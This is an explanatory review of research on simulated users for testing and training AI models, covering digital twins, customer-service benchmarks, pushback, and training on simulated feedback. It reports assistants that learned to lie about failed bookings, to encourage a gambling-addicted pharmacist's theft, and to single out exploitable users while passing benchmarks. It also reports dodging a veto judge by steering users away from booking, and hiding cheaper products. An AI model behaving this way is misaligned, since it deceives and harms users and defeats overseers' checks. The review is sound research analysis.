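The result in the second row is worse than it looks. Judging by the reported odds, people ranked the personalised model first about a third of the time, so always guessing that model would have done as well as the twins that held their own conversations, with no information about the participants. Out-of-date profiles can't explain much of the twins' poor performance, since 92 per cent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still described what they wanted.

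### Position and topics

The order in which the models appeared also strongly affected the twins' rankings. The researchers shuffled the order every time, so the model in each position should have come top a quarter of the time. People ranked the first model shown top 24.1 per cent of the time and the last 28.6 per cent. For twins that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9 and 7.2 per cent.

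Because of the shuffling, this bias cancelled out in the overall ranking and distorted only individual verdicts. If a developer always listed its newest model first, the bias would distort the overall ranking too.

The twins and the real participants also talked about different subjects. The twins tended to discuss work–life balance, universal basic income and remote work. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration to Britain, Israel and Palestine, and the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. In their paper, Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety training also made it avoid starting conversations on sensitive politics. This is a problem for research on values, because the subjects a simulator avoids are often those where people disagree about what an assistant should say.

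The twins also resembled each other far more than the participants did. The researchers measured how far apart any two participants' messages were in meaning, then did the same for any two twins, and the two sets of distances barely overlapped. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where the participants varied most. The daughter's request belongs in that category. If a developer simulated a thousand daughters with different ages, countries and religions, they could still turn out nearly identical.

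A model graded the writing of the people and the twins on scales from 1 to 10. People wrote with typing errors and abrupt fragments, and averaged 7.28 for naturalness, compared with 2.27 for the twins. For sycophancy, here meaning unearned praise and agreement, people averaged 1.18 and the twins 3.41. The twins also kept repeating phrases from their profiles.

The four Llamas under test gave noticeably more opinionated and specific replies to simulated users than to real ones, and their replies were also somewhat more sycophantic. So a test with simulated users can go wrong even if the verdicts are accurate, because the assistant behaves differently than it would with people.

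### Customers with different dialects

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied a setting where the user is the only uncertain part. They used the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order while a language model plays the customer. A program checks whether the agent left the shop's database in the right state and gave the customer all the information they asked for, so the simulated customer affects the score only through the conversation.

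The choice of model to play the customer affected the agent's score a lot. With the same agent and the same 115 tasks, the success rate was 67.0 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator between two versions of its agent could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels, from those it never completed to those it always completed. They picked three tasks from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of them. If $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people at level $i$, $s_i$ its success rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ the share of human attempts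 at that level, the calibration error is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert .$$

At the hardest level, the agent succeeded 0 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 30.8 per cent with Americans, a gap of 30.8 points. At the level where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans, a gap of 21 points. The weighted average gap over all six levels was 15.1 points.

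The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, at 39.4 per cent against 50.6. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 33.4 per cent for the Black speakers and 52.1 for the white speakers, although only 22 Black speakers in that age group took part.

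An overall average can be misleading here. With three tasks at each level, the simulated success rate over all 18 tasks is 50 per cent by construction. The rate for real speakers of Standard American English was 50.6 per cent, so the simulation looks almost perfect for them only because its underestimates on some levels cancelled its overestimates on others.

Part of the error at the hardest level is probably an artefact. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the true simulated success rate on the "0 per cent" tasks is probably above zero. This can't explain the difference between dialects, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results, and the simulated customer happened to resemble some people more than others.

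Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of the vernacular. The differences in success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

### Pushing back

An assistant that never disagrees with its users is a poor adviser, so developers need to know how people react when it does. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations from the public WildChat collection in which the assistant had clearly challenged or clearly endorsed a user's belief. Huang had several simulators write the user's next message and compared their messages with the real ones. A message counted as pushback if the user, real or simulated, doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

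Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each.

After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request. About half of these messages were pushback in different words, and counting them as such would shrink the gap between Luna and real people from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Counting all of them would eliminate the gap. The headline figures therefore probably overstate Luna's indifference to disagreement.

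The more interesting result came when Huang had another model judge whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real people reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, even when that meant arguing against the person it was playing. In one conversation, a user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it fails.

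If the assistant tells a real daughter that cutting off contact would be a mistake, she will probably defend her decision whether or not the assistant has a point. A simulator like Luna might defend it only if the underlying model judges the advice to be wrong. The simulated reaction would then reflect the model's judgment about family duty. A developer who uses a related model as the judge would count that judgment twice, once in the judge's verdict and once in the simulated user's reaction.

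Other simulators came closer to people. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed back after 33.8 per cent of challenges and 25.6 per cent of endorsements, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 43.4 and 23.6 per cent. Both react to disagreement, but they argue far more than real users do. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to real users on both rates, at 13.5 and 7.1 per cent. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations.

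Showing Luna how real users had replied to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still didn't react to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored a realistic difference between its responses to agreement and disagreement. But that instruction explicitly asks for the behavior being measured, so the difference may only reflect Luna's compliance with the prompt.

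Models did all the labelling, and the main judge belongs to the same family as Luna. Huang tried two other judges, and the gap appeared again with one but was near zero with the other. The dependence on correctness is better supported, because it appeared under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

The errors also differ in direction. Kirk and colleagues' twins were much more agreeable than people, while most of Huang's newer simulators were more argumentative than people. The two studies used different prompts and conversations as well as different models, but a developer still can't apply one correction to every simulator.

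Small errors in single reactions can also change how a conversation develops. In PRISM-X, when a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the user then responded in kind. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become less so. These turn-to-turn correlations are small, but a developer who tested for escalating mutual flattery using only these simulators would have found the opposite of what happened with people.

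### Training a better simulator

Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a simple method, prompting a model with a profile, and that better ones exist. One is HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains a model to respond as particular people would. Wu and Khatua describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* how the team spent a month trying to train the model on synthetic responses before giving up.

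One example is a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining your life. A model asked to comment gave a balanced answer. With a more careful prompt, it picked a side, but its reasons hardly varied from one attempt to the next. Real commenters mocked the post, responded emotionally, or analysed why Reddit had become so political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

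The researchers then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and amount of computing. The reward measured how similar in meaning the model's response was to the recorded one. It rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data, so the synthetic results alone would have made the method look successful.

To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen3-8B's own, while human responses covered a much wider and less probable range. A simulator trained on synthetic responses therefore mostly learns to write what language models already tend to write.

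I think the flat curve on real data slightly overstates the failure. If one reader mocks a post and the next agrees with it, you can't tell from the post which of them will reply. A perfect simulator would produce both responses in the right proportions and still often fail to match the one on record. Even so, the rising curve on synthetic data is almost no evidence about real people either way. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case, and suggest that a small amount of real data might help seed more varied examples.

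### Uses that survive these errors

A simulator can be wrong about everyone and still be useful for comparing two options. Let $h(x)$ be people's average score for option $x$, and let $b(x)$ be the simulator's error on it. The simulated difference between two options is

$$\big(h(x)-h(y)\big) + \big(b(x)-b(y)\big).$$

If a simulator overrates two options by the same amount, the error cancels when they are compared. If the two errors differ by less than the real gap between people's ratings of the options, the simulator gets the size of the gap wrong but the order right. An article from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) reports this pattern in a study of GPT-4's predictions about experiments. The model was often good at ranking the effects of different treatments, but it estimated them as about twice as large as they were.

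Simulated people are therefore reasonable for early, cheap work. A researcher can use them to decide which of ten messages to try on real people, and a developer can use them to drop the worst of several models before paying people to test the rest. They can also find faults when the outcome can be checked. If a simulated customer gets an agent to refund the wrong order, the database will show the wrong refund just as it would with a real customer. A test that finds no faults proves much less, because Seshadri and colleagues found that real people exposed different failures.

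The errors don't cancel when the options differ in the respect the simulator gets wrong. Luna shows no difference between the resistance provoked by challenging replies and by endorsing ones, but among real users the difference is 12 points. The supportive and cautious replies to the daughter differ in much the same way, so this is one of the comparisons where a developer should least trust an untested simulator. The same caution applies to benchmarks that use simulated users to put an assistant under social pressure. As Huang points out, a user who mostly objects when the assistant is wrong tests its grasp of facts more than its ability to hold a position.

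Simulators are also a poor source of labels for individuals. With a tau of 0.22 at best, a twin's answer is weak evidence of what its human would prefer, and a company that used twins to personalise its assistant would mostly be fitting it to the simulator's patterns instead of each user's preferences. Simulators also don't make up for surveys that reach some groups badly. Pew found larger errors for Black Americans, and so did Seshadri and colleagues. If a developer trains on those labels, the people simulated least accurately will have the least influence on the result.

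All of these judgments depend on comparisons with real people, and developers now have to take care that survey respondents are real. The Pew Research Center points out that someone could hypothetically earn \$30,000 a month by having AI accounts fill in open online surveys. A developer who tested a simulator on data from such surveys might be comparing one model with another.

### Would a perfect simulator be an aligned AI?

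Better methods might shrink most of these errors. Some writers on AI safety conclude from this that an AI simulating a decent person faithfully enough would already be aligned, because it would do what that person would do. Nobody would have to write down the right values. The developer would only need to make the simulation accurate, which can be checked against how the real person behaves.

In one version of the argument, nobody could distinguish a machine's outputs from a particular person's, even after studying a year of them with enormous computing power. Large organisations of such machines could then do work that no single person could, while each machine remained as trustworthy as the person it copied.

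The argument is sound up to a point. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over everything that could happen in a given situation, between its probability with the simulator and its probability with the person. Then for any harmful act,

$$P_{\text{simulator}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{person}}(\text{harm}) + \varepsilon .$$

If a person would abuse some opportunity one time in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the simulator would abuse it at most 1.1 times in 1,000. We don't have a comparable limit for an assistant trained on preference labels.

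Current simulators fall far short of this. Kirk and colleagues' twins ranked the first model top 44.9 per cent of the time, while people did so 24.1 per cent of the time, so $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.2 on that task. Proving that $\varepsilon$ is tiny would be harder still. It takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful act to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful acts is below one in 10,000. The trials would also have to cover the situations that matter, such as having a thousand copies of oneself or advising millions of strangers at once, and nobody has ever observed a real person in those situations.

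Even with $\varepsilon$ at zero, a simulator would lie to avoid embarrassment, favour friends and abuse power as often as the people it copies. Supporters can reply that societies have long experience of containing these faults, and that a developer could choose unusually good people to copy. Familiar faults are indeed easier to guard against than ones nobody has imagined, but the developer would still have to choose whom to copy. For example, a perfect simulation of the daughter's best friend might support her decision, while one of her mother would beg her to reconsider.

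PRISM-X also suggests that simulators may pick up some human weaknesses before they learn to tell people apart. Each extra point of sycophancy in a model's replies, on the ten-point scale, raised the odds of a participant ranking that model first by about 18 per cent, after adjusting for length. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated users and real participants in this preference for sycophancy.

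## Training on simulated approval and on simulated consequences

Developers can also put simulated users inside the training loop. The assistant talks to them, and training uses their reactions as the reward, so the replies they like become more common. Simulation errors that would only make a survey less accurate do more damage here, because the assistant gets thousands of chances to find a reply that pleases a simulated user for a bad reason.

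Two experiments of this kind had opposite results. In the first, simulated users rated replies straight away, and a previously safe assistant learned to lie to them and encourage their addictions. In the second, simulated shoppers found out what they had bought before they judged the assistant, and it became more honest.

### Rewarding a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model answered simulated users in a batch of situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same Llama model usually played the user too, and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a reply scored 6.7 if the user had a 50 per cent chance of rating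 it 8, a 30 per cent chance of rating it 7 and a 20 per cent chance of rating it 3.

The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest, so they kept 20 out of every 160. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then used the updated assistant in the next round. This method learns from single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs data because real users rarely rate two answers to the same message.

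| Setting | What made the feedback exploitable | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with users tempted to drink, gamble or steal | They liked encouragement | To encourage them |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event with a tool that always fails | They couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it | To claim success, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
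| Political questions | They liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The change took only a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking case, a user who can't see the tool's error message gives the same rating to a real booking and a false report of one, and a lower rating to an honest report of failure. A few replies in the early rounds happened to gloss over the error, and because they got the best ratings, training made them more common. A test suite that accepts a program for exiting early has the same fault, except that in the booking case the cheating succeeds because the user can't see the error.

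### Two users in a hundred

It isn't plausible that every real person in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues gave most of the simulated therapy users better judgment and left only some exploitable. The assistant saw notes describing the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

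A little algebra shows why rarity is such poor protection. Suppose an encouraging reply raises the rating by $g$ with an exploitable user and lowers it by $l$ with anyone else, and let $p$ be the share of exploitable users. An assistant that can't tell the two groups apart gains from encouraging everyone only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l.$$

At $p = 0.02$, $g$ would have to be more than 49 times $l$. But if the assistant can tell which users are exploitable, it can encourage only those users. The right-hand side then becomes zero, and the strategy yields a net gain at any $p$ above zero.

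The assistant can learn to target exploitable users from a trivial cue. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the only difference in the notes was whether the user liked red or blue, and the assistant learned faster than when the exploitable users were labelled gullible. The word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. When the notes and opening messages were identical, and the assistant could judge only from how the conversation went, it gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of exploitable users and 20 per cent of the others.

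Standard tests did not detect the targeting. After training in which 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the assistant scored about the same as the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks contain no users like the ones the assistant had learned to target.

### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data, made up of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, into every round of training. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It improved the benchmark scores, so the assistant looked safer while still harming the same users. This is probably because the two kinds of data don't conflict. An assistant can answer the safety prompts well and still treat a dependent gambler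 differently, because the safety data has no examples of dependent gamblers with notes on file.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a constitution-style prompt, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed replies as bad examples. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

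In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The assistant learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Although the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deceptive, the judge still let many of these conversations through.

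Suppose, for example, that 100 of 160 conversations contain an open lie and get a rating of 8, ten steer the user away from booking and get 6, and 50 admit the error and get 3. Without a judge, the ten thumbs-up all go to lies. If the judge catches every lie but none of the steering, the thumbs-up all go to steering, which made up only a sixteenth of the batch. The judge could be right about 94 per cent of the batch and still be wrong about every reply that the assistant learns to imitate. Feng and colleagues' threshold for imperfect verifiers assumes fixed error rates, but here selecting by rating favours the replies the judge gets wrong.

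In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed for a different reason. The judge removed most of the flagrant conversations, but the assistant still became harmful after training on borderline ones the judge had accepted. A reply that is slightly too encouraging may be harmless on its own and still teach the assistant that encouragement is rewarded.

Reading the assistant's reasoning might not help much either. OpenAI's researchers caught a model cheating on coding tasks by reading the plan it wrote out. But when Williams and colleagues had a trained assistant reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

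### Tests on newer models

These experiments are old for this field. Besides Llama 3, Williams and colleagues tested only Google's Gemma 2, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. Later researchers have tested somewhat newer but still small models, so we know much less about how a leading model of 2026 would respond.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and the models trained on the winning versions. Some runs also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. A separate model then checked the texts for deception and other harmful content, which rose in 18 of 20 comparisons.

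The percentage increases sound worse than the actual rates. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, but only from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches, and that version of the model won hardly any more simulated customers than before. The clearest case was Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent as the audience's approval increased, though disinformation fell in Llama's posts.

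El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2 per cent), which is good evidence that approval from a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. But the result gives little reason to think people were responding to deception, because this model's rate of misleading pitches had risen only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

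*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported a more careful test, using the training setup from *RLVER* (2025), a method for making assistants more empathetic. A simulated user reports an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score becomes the reward. *RLVER* calls these rewards verifiable, apparently because the simulator produces them by a fixed procedure. Anyone can verify that the simulator gave a 90, but not that the user ought to feel that good about the reply.

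About a quarter of the simulated users in *RLVER* privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50 per cent while training Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts where other users had voted on whether the poster was at fault. The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were in the right. Training without any such simulated users barely changed this rate, but each ten-point increase in their share raised it by three to four percentage points.

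Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model had lost the ability to tell who was at fault or had just become readier to take the poster's side. A standard measure of the first is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original model had $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.69. A model with the same $d'$ that endorsed half of the at-fault posters would endorse about 76 per cent of the blameless ones. The trained models moved along roughly this path. They distinguished the two groups at least as well as before and endorsed more of both.

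When posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, it made little difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made this request and 13 when they didn't. So if the daughter asks an assistant trained this way to be frank about whether she is treating her mother unfairly, her request may have little effect.

This looks like the opposite of what Williams and colleagues found, which was that most users kept getting good advice. The difference is in what the assistant could see. *RLVER* hides each user's goal, and the opening message gives only a weak hint of it, so the model applied one policy to everybody. The inequality above then determines the result, and it was easy to satisfy because a quarter of the users wanted validation and the model seldom offered the others a challenge they could reward. When Zhang and colleagues stated the goal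 during training, the model treated users differently according to their goals. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest.

### What a simulated user can prove

One could obviously object that simulated users prove nothing about real ones, and the previous section gives plenty of evidence for this. Simulated users also resemble each other so closely that a trick that works on one will probably work on thousands.

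Williams and colleagues reply that their users don't have to be typical, because it is enough if 2 per cent of real users give feedback that rewards harmful replies. People might give such feedback because they like validation, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the assistant did. The last reason can apply to anyone. For example, a sensible, independent traveller will thank an assistant for a booking if they can't see that it was never made.

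I think this reply works for the claim that such training can go wrong, and there is now direct evidence for its premise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy increased people's trust in AI models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed Claude users' ratings of conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those where the assistant confirmed a persecution story or scripted messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the 2 per cent result is a reason to worry even about rare cases.

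The same problem has occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the ratings probably amplified the problem, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model liked it.

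That reply doesn't support a prediction about real assistants, though. A real assistant would learn to exploit its users only if it sometimes produced the harmful response and the users who liked that response had enough influence on training. Except when remedies were being tested, ratings were the only reward in these experiments. Commercial assistants are trained on many signals at once, and according to OpenAI, its sycophancy problem arose when new signals weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this happens, and they couldn't estimate it from their booking tool because the tool fails every time.

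The reply also doesn't help show that a remedy works, because a safe training method has to work for nearly everyone, while one exploitable group is enough to make a method dangerous. The simulated people in the second experiment therefore have to represent real people more broadly than those in the first.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think that much of the trouble comes from asking for a rating too early. Someone who has just received advice can only rate it by predicting how things will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a model simulates what the user does next and the outcome, and the evaluator sees both before giving feedback.

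Let $s$ be the facts, $z$ the user's state of mind after the conversation, $a(z)$ the action they then take, and $U$ how good the result is for them. In simplified form, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}\big[U(s, a(z))\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s, a(z))\big].$$

The foresight value averages over $b$, what the user believes after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value averages over $P^W$, the simulator's estimate of the facts, made without access to the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user more hopeful. Its words affect the hindsight value only through the action the user takes, so false hope raises that value only if it happens to lead to a better choice.

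Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on shopping. The assistant saw the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask the assistant about the products. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of shops, and the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of its preferences. In the hindsight version, before comparing the shops, the customer learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

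To measure whether customers were really better off, the researchers defined a utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,}\\[2pt] -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A has 8K and costs \$1,860. B costs \$1,010, and its listing doesn't give a resolution. C has 8K and costs \$1,438.

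The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. The customer thinks B is the cheapest suitable set and so expects a utility of $1010/1010 = 1$. As far as the listing shows, B doesn't meet the requirement, so the actual utility is $-1$. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C, which gives a utility of $1438/1438 = 1$. Buying A would have given $1438/1860$, or about 0.77.

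Before the television arrives, both customers expect a score of 1, and the one who believed the lie also thinks she has saved \$428. Immediate feedback would favor the lie even more if no set in the shop had 8K, because an honest answer would then lead to no purchase and a score of 0.

### Results with simulated and real shoppers

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction and utility both range from $-1$ to 1. The second column gives the training algorithm, either PPO (reinforcement learning with a reward model) or DPO (direct training on the preferred and rejected replies).

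| Feedback | Algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase can score below $-1$, so an average of $-0.71$ means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction a lot but made average utility positive. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and online courses. An assistant trained with hindsight on shopping alone also did better on general tests of truthfulness than one trained on immediate feedback.

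Then 200 people each tried one of two assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Right after the conversation, their average ratings out of 5 were nearly the same, 3.74 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second. Average utility was $-0.16$ for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

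This study answers much of the objection about simulated users, at least for shopping. An improvement learned from simulated customers helped real people, by a measure that didn't depend on their first impressions. The separate check on the simulator is weaker. Its preferred shop matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would match all ten about once in 18 attempts. The researchers also assigned the participants their requirements, so nobody had to work out what they wanted or change their mind about it.

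The method also has a gap. In one version, customers learn only about the product they bought, so an assistant can still gain by concealing the others. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A had them for \$950 and Model B had them for \$770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. The utility was $770/950$, or about 0.81. A shop's price list contains all the relevant information, so customers can be shown everything, which would remove the incentive to conceal. The researchers tested such a version on Llama-2-7B with good results.

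### Advice about grief, politics and careers

Liang and colleagues' success depended on being able to simulate what happened to the shopper and on having already decided what would be good for her. They expressed that decision in the customer's prompt, which stated the requirement and the wish for a low price, and in the formula. The formula is reasonable, but it contains judgments. It penalizes an unsuitable \$20 purchase as much as an unsuitable \$2,000 one, and it scores an equal chance of the best purchase or a useless one the same as buying nothing.

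Nobody has such a formula for the daughter's case. Even if we could simulate her family's next ten years, someone would still have to weigh her relief against her mother's grief.

Deciding how far ahead to simulate is already difficult. The first evening is enough to judge a television, but other consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, stopping the simulation after $N$ steps causes an error of at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error could be up to 88 per cent of that difference after simulating one year, and up to 30 per cent after ten years.

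The simulator may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant can't gain by distorting the simulator's errors, since the simulator is never given the conversation. They found a positive utility (0.12) even when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training. But a consistent error would still steer the assistant. If published stories about estrangement mostly end in regret, a model that learned from them may simulate regret for the daughter, and training would then, without any deception, favour the cautious reply.

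The user's own later satisfaction is one candidate for the missing formula. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would catch many bad outcomes. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average when users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false through a conversation gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of them went on believing it. A later rating exposes a mistake only if the user discovers it, which the shopper does because someone tells her the resolution.

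Satisfaction is an odd measure of advice about grief. Suppose a widow asks whether to clear out her husband's clothes. If the score were her reported distress over the next month, training would favour whatever advice got her over him soonest, though many people would think something had gone wrong if she stopped grieving too quickly.

A career choice can change the person who later judges it. A nurse who retrains as a lawyer may come to care about what lawyers care about and be glad she moved, but she might have been just as glad if she had stayed. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, users ended up content with aeroplanes or with cats depending on where they had started. If both simulated futures end in approval, that approval gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

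Sharma and colleagues suggest asking instead whether people's judgments and actions fit their own deeper values. This standard would allow different advice for the daughter and for someone with stricter views on family duty, and it explains what was wrong with the scripted messages. A developer would still need to know the daughter's values, which may include conflicting commitments to loyalty and independence. Her mother's interests would count only as far as the daughter cares about them. That may be the right rule for an assistant, but someone has to make the moral choice to adopt it.

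Simulating later outcomes hardly helps with political questions. If a voter asks whether to support rent control, her vote will almost never change rents, so a yes and a no have nearly identical simulated consequences. Even a perfect forecast of the policy's effects would not settle how to weigh today's tenants against people who will be looking for a flat in ten years. A developer could instead use a narrower standard, such as whether the reply gets the facts right and puts each side's case in terms its supporters would accept.

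Under the narrower standard, hindsight could be useful outside shopping, because most personal advice contains some predictions that can turn out false. An assistant that told the nurse to expect a lawyer's salary within two years, or told the daughter that her mother would come round in a month, would lose reward if the simulation showed otherwise. The nurse would then choose with a realistic idea of the pay, but the simulation has no bearing on how much the pay should matter to her.

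## Alignment data from simulated societies

The simulations in the previous section mostly followed one user at a time. But the daughter's decision also affects her mother, her relatives and anyone they ask to take sides. In a simulated society, a developer has models play many characters who react to each other's conduct, then uses the exchanges to train an assistant. The developer hopes the characters' reactions will teach the assistant what is acceptable, much as other people's reactions teach a child.

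### A hundred characters on a grid

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed 100 characters, played by OpenAI models including GPT-4, on a ten-by-ten grid. One character receives a question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. It looks up how it answered the most similar earlier question, drafts an answer consistent with that one, and shows the draft to some of its neighbours. Each neighbour rates the draft from 1 to 7 for agreement with "shared social values" and explains the rating. The character then revises its answer and stores it in memory. ChatGPT plays observers without memories, who rate both the draft and the revision.

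The researchers started from 9,662 questions and made 169,000 training examples of three kinds:

- **Imitation:** the student model sees a question with several rated answers, and learns to give the best one and avoid the others.
- **Self-critic:** it sees a question and an answer, and learns to write the neighbours' comments.
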